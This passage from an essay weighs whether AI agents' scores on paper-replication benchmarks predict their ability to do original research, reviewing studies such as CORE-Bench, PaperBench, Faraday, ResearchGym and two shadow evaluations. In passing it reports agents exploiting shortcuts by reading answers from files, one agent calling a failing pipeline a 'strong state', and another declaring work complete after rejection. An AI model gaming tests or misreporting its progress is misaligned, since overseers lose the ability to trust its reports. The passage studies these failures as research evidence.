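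All of this comes from one person, who chose papers according to his interests. Some of the methods were so well known that he could consult lecture notes and other explanations, which probably made them easier to reproduce than a new paper would be. Other papers were outside his expertise, and he never reproduced one that needed a computing cluster. His 64% is therefore not a general rate for the field. Still, his results show that an experienced engineer with years to spend can fail on a third of the papers he tries. In most of those cases, he did not suspect that the authors were wrong.

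### Guessing what the paper leaves out

A replicator has to choose a value for every missing setting. Suppose that a paper omits four settings, each of which has three plausible values, and that a training run takes 10 hours. Trying every combination would take

3⁴ × 10 = 810 hours

or about 34 days on one machine. A replicator who knows the field might be able to fix three of the settings from experience and try only the fourth, which takes 30 hours. Knowing which settings matter, and what other researchers normally use, is part of what Collins's scientists learned on their visits.

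The benchmarks leave some of this work to the agent. PaperBench's addendum includes clarifications from each paper's authors, so the agent's position is closer to Raff's when authors replied to him than when they didn't. RECLAIM provides no such help, so the agent has to guess more, especially for papers without code.

### Telling a bug from a false claim

When a replicator's results don match the published ones, the cause may be a bug in the replicator's code, a wrong guess about a missing setting, an error in the paper or bad luck. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes first-hand how hard it can be to tell which. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Rahtz tried to reproduce a method by OpenAI and DeepMind in which the rewards come from human feedback. A second network, the reward predictor,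 is trained on pairs of video clips of the program's behaviour to predict which clip people would prefer.

Rahtz expected the project to take three months of his spare time, and it took eight. Getting the code to work in an environment he had thought simple took four times as long as writing the first version.

For a couple of months his training runs failed and he didn't know why. The reward predictor was accurate, so the obvious check didn't find the fault. Then he tried giving the program the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and it improved much more than he expected. He wanted to know why the improvement was so large, and realised that subtracting one frame from the next removed the background. This led him to the fault, which was in how his code rescaled the pixels and rewards.

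Debugging resembles original research on a small scale. Rahtz describes it as gathering evidence, forming hypotheses, testing the most likely ones and starting again. When each run took 10 hours, he made faster progress by running fewer experiments and spending more time, sometimes several days, thinking about what he could learn from each. Owen's participants similarly said that a bug or odd result mid-project starts a smaller cycle of hypotheses and experiments within the larger one. Unlike someone testing a new idea, however, Rahtz could be fairly sure that a working version existed.

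Chance made the problem harder. Near the end, Rahtz went back to a simple task that his program had already learned and ran three more copies with the same settings. Only one succeeded. If one in three was the true success rate, the probability that three runs in a row would fail, with nothing wrong in the code, is

(2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30%

A replicator who saw three failures could easily start looking for a bug that didn't exist. They would need eight runs to bring the probability of seeing only failures below 5%. Rahtz estimated that each run on the video game Pong took about 10 hours and cost about $5, so eight runs would cost about $40 for every idea he wanted to test.

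Agents in the 2025 PaperBench experiments had 12 hours in total, enough for about one run of that length, so the test could hardly require an investigation like this one. The Code-Dev scores that Qwen reported in 2026 are even weaker evidence of this skill, because an agent can earn them without checking whether its program learns anything. Also, because of how PaperBench selected its papers, an agent would usually be right to blame its own code for a failed replication.

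### Deciding what counts as a match

Results almost never agree exactly, and a replicator has to decide how close is close enough. Raff set himself these rules:

- He had to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims.
- For very large improvements, the same order of magnitude was enough. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times would do.
- When a paper compared methods, his rankings had to agree with at least 90% of the published ones.
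- As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the paper's, and judged results such as generated images by eye.

Even these rules need interpretation. To illustrate the rule about rankings, Raff imagines a method that is the most accurate on 95% of tasks, and says that his version should win on at least 95% × 90% = 81% of them. The product is actually 85.5%, so anyone repeating his study would have to decide whether an attempt that won on 83% had succeeded.

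A stricter or looser rule for what counts as a successful reproduction can change the success rate a good deal. Some of the RECLAIM runs that carried out the experiment faithfully but missed the target number might have passed under Raff's rules.

Deciding whether an experiment has worked is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Builders of a TEA laser could tell that it worked because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied physicists who were building the first gravitational-wave detectors. They disagreed about whether a good detector should pick up any waves at all, so they couldn't agree on whether someone had repeated the experiment properly. Further repetition couldn't settle the dispute. Someone reproducing a published result can check their work against a known number, much as the laser builders could check the beam, but someone testing a new idea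 may have no such check.

Benchmarks leave almost none of this decision to the agent, because PaperBench's rubrics and RECLAIM's tolerances settle it in advance. A benchmark that rewards agreement with the paper can also fail to test a more important judgment, whether the paper's comparison was fair. Raff cites a study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), who could reproduce only seven of 18 papers on recommendation systems with reasonable effort. For six of those seven, properly tuned older methods did better than the new one. An agent that copied the original, badly tuned comparisons would have matched the papers and earned full marks. A good replicator working without a rubric might have noticed the problem, as these three did.

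The argument from missing details is therefore much stronger for replication as Raff and Rahtz practised it than for the benchmarks. An agent that could take an arbitrary paper, fill in the missing details without help, and work out whether a failure was its own fault or the authors' would be doing much of what researchers do when they interpret their own experiments. PaperBench requires less of this than RECLAIM does, and Code-Dev requires less than the full PaperBench.

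Rahtz's own assessment also limits what the argument can show. He took on the project to become a better researcher, but felt afterwards that his engineering had improved a lot and his research ability hardly at all. He thought the much harder part of research was coming up with ideas that are interesting but also concrete and tractable. But he is one person judging his own progress, and after months spent on bugs he may not have noticed what he had learned about designing experiments. He also thought the two sets of skills overlap, and suggested that anyone who wants to improve both should find a paper with clean code and try to extend it.

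## The case that replication is a prerequisite or an indicator

Replication scores could be useful evidence about the ability to do original research even if the two activities are different. One argument is that replication is a prerequisite, because an agent that can't rebuild known results can't be trusted to produce new ones. A low score then counts heavily against an agent, but a high score isn't enough to show that it can do original research. Another argument is that replication is an indicator, because it draws on many of the same abilities as original research, so agents that do well at one will tend to do well at the other. In that case a high score counts in an agent's favour too.

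### Known results before new ones

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make the prerequisite argument most directly in *CORE-Bench*, their test of whether agents can rerun published work. They write that before agents can automate scientific research, "they must be able to reproduce existing results". They add that reproducing old work is easier than doing new work, especially when the new work involves reproducing earlier methods for comparison.

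Replication also helps us decide whether to trust an agent, because we can check its answer when it repeats a published experiment but often can't when it runs a new one. In *ReplicationBench*, a replication test in astrophysics, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that we must assess whether agents' work is faithful and correct before we use them for novel research. If an agent often gets wrong answers where we can check them, we have little reason to believe its answers elsewhere.

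But an AI system that can't replicate anything could still supply the idea behind an original result. For example, a language model that can't install a software library might propose a new training method, which a team of engineers then builds and finds to work. Some human research is already organised a little like this, since the senior researchers Owen interviewed left more of the coding to others. Somebody still has to get the experiments right, so the prerequisite argument holds for the project as a whole, and for an agent working alone. A low replication score is therefore evidence that an AI system can't do research alone, but not that it can't contribute ideas.

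Rerunning a paper's code is a doubtful prerequisite for original research, even for an agent working alone. Much of the difficulty in CORE-Bench comes from getting someone else's code to run when its software libraries are missing or incompatible. An agent designing its own experiment can choose libraries that work, and needs other people's code mainly for comparisons. Replicating a paper from its text is a better candidate for a prerequisite, because the agent has to build a correct experiment.

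### When a low score isn't the agent's fault

A low score shows inability only if the agent itself caused the failures, and many failures on CORE-Bench had other causes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested many models with the same surrounding software, called CORE-Agent. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 42% with CORE-Agent, then 78% when the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents.

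Carlini also found grading errors (Kapoor 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). The grader had rejected correct answers to eight tasks, in some cases because of tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task was impossible because a link to its data no longer worked. Correcting these errors raised the score to 95%. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*) later built a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks and again found large differences between runs of the same model.

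| Model | Software around it | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CORE-Agent | Original | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI (OpenAI's) | Corrected | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Original, regraded | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent | Corrected | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | Corrected | 94.9% |

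GPT-5's score of 26.7% understated even its ability to rerun code, so it was not proof that the model couldn't do research. Kapoor adds that many grading errors were discovered only once agents were good enough to encounter them. When the best score was around 20%, there was little sign that the test itself was at fault. Before a low score can support the prerequisite argument, therefore, someone has to try the model with good software and read through its failures.

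### What the CORE-Bench researchers did after agents passed

Kapoor planned to test agents on a private set of further papers, and then to have them reproduce real papers on a large scale. He didn't announce that they were ready for original research. He warned that real papers might be harder, because the code for each CORE-Bench paper runs in under 45 minutes and the agent has to recover only some of the results. He and several colleagues later tested original research separately, in a study by Kirgis and colleagues that used questions from unpublished papers. His caution and the separate test fit the view that passing a reproduction test is necessary but not sufficient for doing original research.

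Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder, so some of the passes were less impressive than they looked. After they fixed or removed these tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4% (38 of 39 tasks), which shows that agents can rerun code of this sort.

Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code in ready-to-run packages, and kept only those whose code they could run themselves. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, criticise this as a bias towards projects that were already reproducible. This selection also weakens the argument from trust, because an agent tested only on working code never has to notice that something can't be reproduced.

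Other findings by Nadgir and colleagues suggest that an agent that passes may still be far from doing original research. When a paper's original code failed, agents could repair it or write their own. Repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%, and the gap was the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both. Rewriting is closer to replication, so a near-perfect score for rerunning code overstates how well an agent can rebuild an experiment.

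Nadgir and colleagues also had five agents, running on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate their confidence in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. This matters little in a test with an answer key, but original research has none, so these agents would have been little help in judging whether a result was sound. Newer models may do better.

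### Why one score might predict another

Starace and colleagues argue in the PaperBench paper's impact statement that replicating research from scratch indicates autonomy and expertise, and that a high-scoring model would therefore have "a non-trivial capacity to tackle real-world, open-ended ML research tasks". Ye and colleagues call correct and faithful replication "likely predictive of agent quality and reliability during open-ended workflows in similar domains".

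These claims are cautious. An agent could have a non-trivial capacity for research and still be much worse at it than a doctoral student, and Ye and colleagues limit their prediction to similar fields. They offer this prediction as their reason for testing replication, not as a finding. It would have been hard to check at the time, because the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 19.3%.

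The prediction could be right if there is a common factor, meaning a general ability that affects performance on many different tasks. Psychologists use this idea to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In agents, the general ability might include understanding technical writing, writing correct code and noticing mistakes. A simple version of the model is:

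replication score = general ability + skill specific to replication

research score = general ability + skill specific to original research

Suppose that the specific skills are unrelated to each other and to general ability, and that both vary by the same amount. Then the correlation between the two scores is

r = V(general) / [V(general) + V(specific)]

where V is the variance, a measure of how much agents differ. If the variance of general ability is 81 and that of each specific skill is 19, r is 81/100, or 0.81. Replication scores would then predict research performance well, even though a replicator never has to choose a problem.

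The same model explains why the prediction may fail among the strongest agents. Suppose that the best agents differ only a third as much in general ability as agents do overall. Variance depends on the square of the differences, so it falls from 81 to 9. If the specific skills still vary as much as before, the correlation is

9 / (9 + 19) ≈ 0.32

Replication and original research depend on general ability as much as they did before, but the best agents now have such similar general ability that specific skills account for most of the differences between them. Replication scores can therefore separate weak models from strong ones and still be the wrong way to decide which of two leading models is the better researcher.

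### Evidence for a common factor

Scores on different tests have risen together, which is some rough evidence of a common factor. The best scores on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks and on PaperBench Code-Dev have both climbed from below 50% to above 90%. But any two tests on which newer models do better will correlate across generations of models, whether developers improved one general ability or many separate skills at the same time.

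The ranking of models can also change with the software around them. Kapoor reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent, while the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 rose to 78% and Opus 4.1 fell by almost 10 points. The scores therefore depend partly on how well a model and its software work together, not only on a general ability that belongs to the model.

A correlation among strong agents may reveal little. Nadgir and colleagues ran the same 12 agents on the corrected CORE-Bench and on 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. The correlation between the agents' published scores on the two sets is only about 0.05, even though both involved the same kind of work.

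That doesn't mean rerunning physics code and rerunning medical code are separate abilities. All 12 agents scored at least 84% on both tests, so they differed by only a few tasks, and chance could easily account for their order. The agents were also just five models run at different settings. Similarly, replication and original research could still be related even if the best replicators of 2026 weren't the best at original research. A much better check would be to give original research to agents that differ widely in how well they replicate.

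### Training an agent to replicate

An indicator can also stop working when developers train for it. If training improves only the skill specific to replication, the score rises without any improvement in research ability. Nadgir and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem. Developers who keep testing on one benchmark adjust their prompts, tools and time limits in response to the failures they see, which gradually fits the agent to that benchmark.

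Faraday, an agent from August 2026, is a much more direct case. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to direct OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion by one outside estimate. Faraday decides what to investigate and can hand the coding to the larger model.

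The training tasks come from Replica, a set of 310 tasks that Falck and colleagues made from 100 well-known papers. For each task, a program blacks out one results figure. The agent gets the rest of the paper, one hour and one seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure. If the original experiment is too big for that, the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same thing. GPT-5.5 grades the attempt on how well it matches the hidden figure, supports the paper's claim and implements the method, and on whether the agent used its computing time well and acted honestly.

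Faraday trained on 242 of the tasks, all from machine-learning papers. Each time it was given a task, it made eight attempts, and the training reinforced what it did in the better-graded ones. Falck and colleagues kept the other 68 tasks for testing; these came from papers that apply AI to the sciences.

Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. To test whether better instructions could close the gap, Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, but this hardly narrowed it.

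Faraday is also the closest test of the case in which one system has the ideas and another implements them. Before training, the small model could already call GPT-5.5, yet it did worse than every other agent in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 alone. After training, the pair did better than GPT-5.5 alone. Directing experiments is therefore partly separate from coding them, and a model can improve at directing them while another model writes much of the code. The separation isn't complete, because Faraday can write code too.

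Some of what Faraday learned looks like experimental taste, the part of research taste used once the problem is chosen. In one task, a network failed to learn to produce a rhythm, and the coding agent tried to set the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. But Falck and colleagues took their examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so the examples don't show how often it behaves like this.

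The grading is a bigger concern. GPT-5.5 gave both the training rewards and the final scores, so Faraday, unlike its rivals, was trained to satisfy this judge. Falck and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on tasks where it disagreed most with a simpler judge. The rank correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.19, meaning they ranked about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two humans agreed on about 65%. In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the study included only cases where the judge had already given Faraday a strong advantage.

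In one test, Falck and colleagues went beyond ordinary replication by having Claude Opus 4.8 invent two variants of an experiment from each of ten papers, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants. This is closer to original research because there is no published figure to match, but Claude, rather than the agents, still chose the question. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge on such tasks. If it still rewarded agents for supporting the claim, it would have penalised an agent that correctly found an invented claim to be false.

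Faraday and Claude also attempted eight tasks with much more computing power, and Faraday did better on five. If the two were equally good, Faraday would do at least that well 36% of the time. These tasks were still replications, so the results add little evidence about the ability to do original research.

Falck and colleagues argue that filling in what a paper leaves out may take the same skill an agent needs to design its own experiments. They note that many human researchers start by replicating existing results. If they are right, training on replication also improves general ability, and the scores remain a good indicator of it. Faraday's gains on papers from other fields show that what it learned extends beyond its training papers, but not that it got better at anything except replication. Rahtz's impression was that replication had mainly improved his engineering, which is a reason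 to doubt Falck and colleagues' argument.

Until someone tests a model trained on replication on original research, a 20-point gain from that training is weaker evidence of research ability than the same gain without it. The problem is likely to grow, because published results are ready-made training targets and Falck and colleagues generate their tasks almost automatically. Forecasters would need to know whether a developer had trained its model on such tasks, but developers rarely describe their training data in that much detail.

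## Do agents that can implement experiments also answer open questions?

If replication is a good indicator of research ability, an agent that implements experiments well should also do reasonably well without being given a plan, but it may fail if replication only requires carrying out someone else's. Researchers have tested this by giving capable agents an open question, and by varying how much of the answer agents are given for the same task.

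### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The paper isn't public yet, so the agent can't find the answer on the web or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, so they know it better than most conference reviewers. Ordinary reviewing is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

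Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether one can break a language model's stable patterns of behaviour into traits, and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, for example in medicine or finance. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

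The researchers chose these questions, so the study doesn't test how well agents choose problems. The researchers avoided hinting at promising approaches, but their TabPFN instructions explained why existing detectors fall short and listed four features of the models that a better detector could use.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had six days, including a one-day extension, to do the work. It also had $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and web access. It could delegate parts of the work to subagents and get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

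The agents did all the engineering without human help. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. The agents did better than the researchers' colleagues had expected. Nine of 11 surveyed before the runs predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

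The authors of the original papers nevertheless rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several warning signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It concluded that no internal signal could beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who wrote the review, called this a "proof by example" fallacy because the agent generalised from a few failures to all possible signals. He agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work. The agent also proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions, but Nguyen thought it had appeared in earlier papers.

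In the Personas run, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the other reviewer, pointed out that this could exaggerate how well the method works. But he found it interesting that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave harmfully in general.

Most of these criticisms concern experimental design and interpretation, but one concerns replication. The TabPFN agent compared its detector with its own reimplementation of a competing method, although that method's code was public. Nguyen asked for a check against the original code, since beating a poor reimplementation is weak evidence that the detector is better than the competing method. An original paper can therefore depend on competent replication of earlier work, which is consistent with the prerequisite argument.

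### What went wrong in the runs

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas if the results were negative, even though negative results from such weak tests are poor evidence against them. The Personas agent had hoped to show that traits carry over to behaviours it hadn't trained, but gave up this claim after one early test found no effect. Africa thought the small training sets were largely why the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviour it wanted to study.

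The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity, mostly adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision and received a "Weak Reject" each time. Africa wrote that the hypotheses in his agent's run "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

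Neither agent abandoned its failing approach and started again, which a researcher can do even when out of ideas. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining 100-plus hours arguing in its paper that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for. The study may have encouraged this by requiring the agent to submit a paper rather than letting it simply report that it had failed.

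Both agents used their resources badly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Each agent left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Each had a paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

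### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the limits of two papers

OpenClaw might have held the agents back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. The new agent made better use of real data by finding a dataset whose distribution had actually shifted. But it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no novel contribution. It also managed its budget badly, though in a different way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate at scale or write the paper.

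Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. If an agent had a 50% chance of producing an acceptable paper, it would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% level, two failures rule out only a success rate above about 78%, since

(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

Before the runs, 12 surveyed colleagues gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Two rejections are weak evidence against that estimate, because an agent with a 30% chance on each question would fail both times in 49% of cases. The reviews and logs are more informative, because they show papers well below the standard and similar mistakes in every run. Still, two questions are too few to establish what the title of the accompanying essay says, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

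The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. The complaint is reasonable, but it could also lead a grader to mark down a good paper that took a different direction. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the TabPFN paper who took part in the reviewing, was also on the team that ran the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews, and the logs for cases where the original paper is public, so that others can check their interpretation.

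There was also no human comparison. The original authors had months and used far more computing time, and nobody has tested what a good researcher could do with these questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. So a shortage of resources probably doesn't explain the Opus failures, but we still don't know whether a human would have done better.

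The results cover models available in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They also cite a concurrent study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks*, in which experts compared papers by specialised AI systems with published studies in the natural sciences. Those experts hadn't written the original studies, so they had less reason to favour the original approach. But the studies were already public, so it is harder to rule out that the systems had seen the answers.

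### Removing the code

Agents failed without a plan in the shadow evaluations, but those evaluations don't measure how much better the agents would have done with one. To measure that, researchers have to vary how much of the answer they give an agent.

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies how much code an agent must write. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four machine-learning papers that other people had already replicated. It deletes one or more functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the released code. The agent must rewrite them, run the experiments and report the results. It can read the paper with the numerical results removed, and it passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

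| Functions removed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36.5% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Two, if errors simply multiply | 13.3% | 12.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |

The pass rates kept falling as Kim and colleagues removed more functions, bringing the task closer to full replication, and for most models they were negligible by five. We should expect most of this decline from ordinary errors. If the functions were equally hard and its errors independent, an agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time (0.365²) and five right 0.6% of the time. The observed rates for two functions are somewhat lower than expected, perhaps because the agent also has to pass more tests. With at most 100 tasks at each level, chance could also explain some of the difference.

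AutoExperiment therefore shows how quickly small coding errors add up in a long project. It doesn't show what happens when an agent has no plan, because the paper being reproduced still describes the method and the remaining code shows where each function fits. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this in one experiment, where they removed the paper as well. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it. The surrounding code was usually enough to work out what the function should do. The paper mattered more as they removed more functions, and with four missing, GPT-4o failed every task without it.

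All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best agents of 2026 make far fewer coding errors. High reliability on each function makes an agent much more likely to get several right together. An agent that gets each function right 95% of the time would get all five of five functions right 77% of the time.

### Giving hints about a known improvement

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) varies how much of the plan the agent is given. It is based on a public competition to train a small language model, the size of the original GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. For each of 19 records, the agent receives the previous record's code and tries to make it faster. In some runs it gets no hint, and in others it gets one or more of three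 descriptions of what the next record-holder changed: pseudocode (an outline of the program), a short text or a miniature paper.

The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If humans cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cuts it to nine, the agent recovers 50% of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues ran each model with five ways of searching for a solution, so the table gives ranges.

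| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 20% | Below 20% |
| Short text | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Miniature paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Without hints, none of the agents, including those using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered more than 20% on average. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered up to 46%, so withholding the plan cut its best result by more than half. The miniature paper, the hint most like what a replicator receives, gave o3-mini little or no advantage over having no hint. Pseudocode, which is already partly translated into code, helped much more.

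DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and produced faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the program almost unchanged. A good plan can thus lower the score of an agent that can't carry it out. A small gap between scores with and without a plan may therefore mean either that the agent can find a good plan by itself or that it can't use the one it's given.

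Agents have since improved at this competition. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had beaten the human baseline in a large automated search. The agents had no human improvement to copy, but they had a fixed target and could test every change by timing it. The search was therefore a weaker test of open-ended research than the shadow evaluations, where the agent also has to decide what counts as a good answer.

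### Withholding the published method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) requires the agent to invent its own method. The benchmark draws on five papers from leading 2025 conferences. For each paper, the agent gets the research goal, the data, the evaluation code and working versions of earlier methods, but not the method the paper introduced. The agent tries to beat the best earlier method, the baseline, and can grade its own work as it goes.

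Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each paper, normally with 12 hours and $10 for calls to the model. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. In that run, where the task was explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the published method, with a different approach. However, its reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% loss on another.

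Garikaparthi and colleagues repeated the tasks with a hint that briefly described the core idea of the withheld method, to find out whether the agent lacked ideas or failed to carry them out. The table gives each score as a percentage of the published method's score. The baseline column comes from the scores in their paper.

| Task | No hint, average | No hint, best of three | With hint | Baseline |
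|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 40% | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Splitting materials-science text into units for a model | 17% | 49% | 83% | 99% |
| Matching images and text | 63% | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 64% | 107% | No valid result | 96% |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 14% | 34% | 2% | 83% |
| Average | 39% | 76% | 53% | 95% |

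Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do, because it never reached the baseline even when it knew an idea that works. The reinforcement-learning task supports this conclusion. The hint described a generator to produce extra training experience, and the agent's plan showed that it understood the hint. But the generator never produced anything, and the store for its output stayed empty throughout the run.

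The hint probably helped somewhat, however. Each task seems to have had only one hinted run, so the fairest comparison is with the average run without a hint. The hinted run scored higher on three of the five tasks, and the average over all five rose from 39% to 53%. Scores vary so much from run to run that this could be chance. The results are consistent with a useful idea raising the score somewhat but leaving most of the problem unsolved.

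The last column is a better guide to the agent's research ability than the high percentages elsewhere in the table. The agent was given the baseline code at the start, so an agent that only ran that code would have averaged about 95%. Apart from the one successful run, the agent's own methods performed worse than the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Claude Code nearly matched the baseline on one task, but neither agent beat it on any of the five.

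### Ideas, judgment or persistence

Agents do worse without a plan in most of these experiments, but how much worse depends on whether they can use a plan when given one. The best o3-mini result fell by more than half without hints. The GPT-5 agent's average score in ResearchGym fell by about a quarter, and GPT-4o's score barely fell when Kim and colleagues hid the paper but left most of the code. Such a drop could have several causes, and forecasters would draw different conclusions from each.

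A shortage of ideas explains some of it. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the task of learning without forgetting, and every one combined a small set of added parameters with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered for earlier categories, though the agents gave their methods different names. The supplied baselines may have led them to this approach. The agents also rarely looked for inspiration in the literature, though their instructions strongly encouraged it. In the shadow evaluations, however, both sets of authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Those agents struggled later, when their first ideas failed and they needed better ones.

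Weak persistence is harder to separate from the rest. Kim and colleagues found that persistence helps when an agent can see that its code is broken. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks when it could run and repair its code, compared with 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. But when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve, because the agents mostly spent the time on retries. GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget on the TabPFN question and still failed. More effort seems to help with errors the agent can see, and much less when the agent is working on the wrong thing.

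Poor judgment during the experiment fits the widest range of evidence, since agents in several runs misjudged what their results showed. In one ResearchGym run, the training crashed and the log file stopped changing. The Claude Code agent noticed that the log had stopped, but decided that the computer was probably just slow to save its output, and was still waiting more than nine hours later. In the reinforcement-learning run with the empty store, the agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its program was earning about 17 points and the baseline earned 3,395. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the opposite mistake and dropped an idea because a weak test came out negative.

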